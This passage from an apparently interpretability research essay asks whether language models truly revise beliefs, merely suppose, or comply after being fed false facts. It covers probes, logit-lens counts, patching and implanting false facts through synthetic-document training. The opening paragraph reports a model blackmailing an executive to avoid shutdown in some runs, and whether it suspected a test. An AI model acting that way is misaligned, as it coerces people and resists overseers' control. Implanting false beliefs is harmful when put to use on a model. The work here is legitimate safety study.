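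Sutradhar and Roger came closer to testing whether a model acts on what it is told. They placed a trained 27-billion-parameter model in an invented company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and used the markers to tell it that the situation was real. It blackmailed him in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without the added fact. The model rarely suspected it was being tested even without the added fact, so there was little suspicion to remove.

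### Looking for the old answer inside the model

Even a probe trained on several kinds of context has no labels for what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues found that an ordinary truth probe scored most prompted facts as true and the facts those replaced as false. From the probe alone, we would conclude that the prompt had changed the model's beliefs. But when challenged, the model often gave up claims that the same kind of prompt had produced.

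They then trained a stricter probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using a mixture of implanted false facts, implanted true facts and facts they hadn't implanted, and tested it on a fact left out of training. It classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but failed on the most plausible SDF facts, which a linear probe apparently couldn't distinguish from real knowledge.

The researchers found that some of the features that lowered the stricter probe's truth score responded to hypothetical scenarios. This hints that the model might store implanted facts partly as suppositions. If so, ordinary probes miss that status signal. But other features responded to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have learned the style of the training documents.

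Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that translates a middle-layer state into words the model is disposed to produce later. They counted how many of the top ten words at each layer meant something like "false" or "mistaken". Just after the original model read a false fact, the average count was 0.53, compared with 0.007 after a true one. The original model therefore seems to have registered the falsehood before anyone asked a question. In the trained model, the counts were 0.013 and 0.010, respectively.

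The trained model may have stopped treating the facts as false, or the training may have weakened the signal. The count also fell for false statements in the system prompt outside the markers, from 1.74 in the original model to just over 0.3 in the trained ones. The experiment also lacks a comparison with facts that the model only supposes, which it might not keep treating as false either.

### Changing or moving the state

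To show which city the model uses, a researcher has to change the stored city and then check more than one output. Suppose the model has read the guide and the researcher replaces the state that represents Rome as the tower's location with one that represents Paris. If the answer, the nearby landmarks and the booking all change to Paris, the same state controlled all three, as belief revision predicts. If the landmarks change but the booking was already for Paris before the replacement, the state belonged to a supposition, as in conditional answering. If the word "Rome" disappears from the answer but nothing else changes, the state probably encoded a reply, as in compliance. The interventions on memory heads and source directions described earlier mostly measured answers to the original question or closely related ones, so they can't distinguish these outcomes.

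A researcher who changes only one position might wrongly conclude that a model isn't using Rome, because the city may also influence the answer through other positions. Ding traced how a day kept affecting predictions after it was corrected, by stopping later positions from attending to the original statement. In six of the nine models, blocking only the final answer's access made no difference, because positions in between had already picked up the old value. In the other three, much of the old value reached the answer directly from the original statement.

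The earlier patching example reused the same question without the guide, so it can't distinguish a belief from a prepared answer. It is more useful to patch the state into a different request, also without the guide, such as "Plan a morning's walk that takes in the Eiffel Tower". If the model plans a walk through Rome, the copied state carried something about the tower's location. The same state can also be patched into "What is the capital of Peru?". If the model answers "Rome", the state carried a word or an instruction to repeat it.

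Even if the patched model describes a walk through Rome, the patch may have carried over the whole supposition rather than a belief. An experiment could compare this patch with one taken after a novel that places the tower in Rome and one taken after "Suppose the tower is in Rome". If all three have the same effect, the patched state doesn't record whether the model believes the claim.

Ding ran a related patching experiment on grammar. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, then must give up that reading at "ran". The abandoned reading still affected how models continued later sentences. Replacing the states at "the deer" with those from a version with a comma after "hunted" reduced this effect to 37 percent of its original size on average, and to almost nothing in the two largest models. Replacing the states for the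 rest of the sentence did not reduce it. If beliefs work the same way, copying only the last state after the guide could miss what the model stored while reading the claim, so researchers should also patch the positions in the claim.

### The Eiffel Tower results we would hope to see

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. Each is the percentage of runs in which the result fits Rome. The last column describes a model that is supposing but sometimes carries the supposition into other tasks, as human readers of fiction do.

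| Test after the model has read the guide | Revised | Supposing | Complying | Supposing, with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is the tower?" | 97 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| "In reality, where is it?" | 92 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| "From your own knowledge, where is it?" | 90 | 4 | 3 | 25 |
| "Is the tower nearer the Vatican or the Louvre?" | 94 | 95 | 20 | 95 |
| Booking a trip to see the tower | 90 | 3 | 3 | 55 |
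| The same booking after a novel replaces the guide | 6 | 3 | 3 | 55 |
| The same booking after the publisher admits a misprint | 10 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| A probe's reading of the tower's actual location | 88 | 12 | 10 | 45 |
| The same booking with the stored city changed to Paris | 8 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Planning a walk after patching in the state from the guide | 70 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The original question doesn't separate the three, since every column is close to 100. Only the question about the Vatican and the Louvre clearly separates supposing from complying. The booking separates revision from a clean supposition, but a researcher might read a result of 55 percent as partial revision. Replacing the guide with a novel exposes the leak, because the revised model stops booking Rome and the leaky one doesn't.

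### The smallest set of tests

No single row of the table would be enough, because every result can have an explanation other than the favoured one. A model might book Rome because a supposition carried over into a task it wasn't meant for, or say "Paris" on request because the new instruction made it revise its belief again. A probe might detect Rome when the model is only supposing it, and an intervention can show that an internal state affects the answer without showing what attitude the model takes to its content.

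Four tests together should be enough to separate the three in a case like the Eiffel Tower, if the researchers first confirm that the model knew the right answer without the guide. This set is also a synthesis, and no study discussed so far ran all four on the same facts.

1. Ask for a consequence inside the frame that the guide doesn't state. A model that is only complying should fail, while the other two should succeed.
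2. Give the model a decision outside the frame, in the same conversation. A revised model should act on Rome and a supposing one on Paris.
3. Repeat the decision with a better source, a worse source, a novel and an unrelated text. Only revision predicts that the decision will follow the quality of the evidence. Acceptance for practical reasons, or a leak, should not.
4. Change the stored city and repeat the first two tests. If the inference and the decision change together, the model was using one representation for both.

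The experiment needs all four parts to distinguish revision, supposition and compliance. Without the unstated consequence, supposition and compliance look the same, because the model books a ticket to Paris in both cases. Without the decision, revision and supposition look the same. If the sources don't vary, a supposition that affects behavior outside the hypothetical can look like revision. Without the intervention, we can't rule out that the model learned separate habits for answering and for booking, which training against a belief test could teach it.

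The third test needs the most care, since a model can follow good sources without believing them. Checking how the source affects the booking, rather than a quiz answer, makes that less likely because nobody has asked for the source's answer. If developers had trained a model on these tests, passing all four would prove little.

### Partial and divided beliefs

Some models will give results between the columns. One reason is partial belief, like the father's after his neighbour's report about the ferry. An average can't show this, because a model that acts on the false version of a fact in half of its decisions might have fully accepted half of the false facts or be 50 percent confident in each one.

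Decisions with different confidence thresholds, like those Smolin and Wilder used, can distinguish full acceptance of some false facts from partial confidence in all of them. Suppose a model faces two decisions for each of 100 false facts, and acting requires at least 20 percent confidence in one and at least 80 percent in the other. A model that fully accepts 50 facts and rejects the rest will act on 50 at either threshold. A model that is 50 percent confident in all of them will act on 100 at the lower threshold and none at the higher one.

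A belief can also vary with the question. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, when it follows an inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a similar difference in Minerva-7B. The model went wrong on 18 of 25 prompts that presupposed a falsehood, but on only 3 of 25 in another framing, which the study labels "false premise".

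We could say that the gravity model believes the inverse cube law when it calculates and the inverse square law when it criticises. A dispositionalist might say it only partly believes either. Compliance could also explain the criticism, since a request to find an error implies there is one. We could test this by adding texts with no errors. If the model also objected to correct statements about gravity, the request would be producing the objection. If it objected only to the inverse cube law, it would still have the old knowledge but be failing to use it in calculations.

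Other results fit none of the three descriptions. In Ding's experiment, a model could still lean towards Thursday after reading that the meeting was on Monday. The text no longer asserted Thursday, nobody had asked the model to suppose it, and no instruction called for it. Thursday still influenced the model, but it lacked the wider role in reasoning that would make it a belief or a supposition. Similarly, a model that hedges after a user presses it may have become less confident in the right answer without becoming more confident in the wrong one.

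Training can also change more than the belief it targets. Sutradhar and Roger checked whether their models could still tell real things from invented ones, with no false fact in the prompt. They had each model complete sentences such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is", where orrenite is an invented mineral, and calculated

p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional")).

Their separation score is the average p(real) for 24 real things minus the average for 24 invented things of the same types. A score of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean the model couldn't tell them apart.

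| Model | p(real) for real things | p(real) for invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF on a single false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe facts in the markers | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

All three kinds of model did much better with famous fiction such as Hogwarts, with separations above 0.92. But after training on one false fact, a model gave an invented mineral or river about a one in three chance of being real. It had become more willing to treat unfamiliar names as real, which is a change in how it judges claims in general. This wasn't belief revision in response to evidence, because the training documents didn't mention most of these names.
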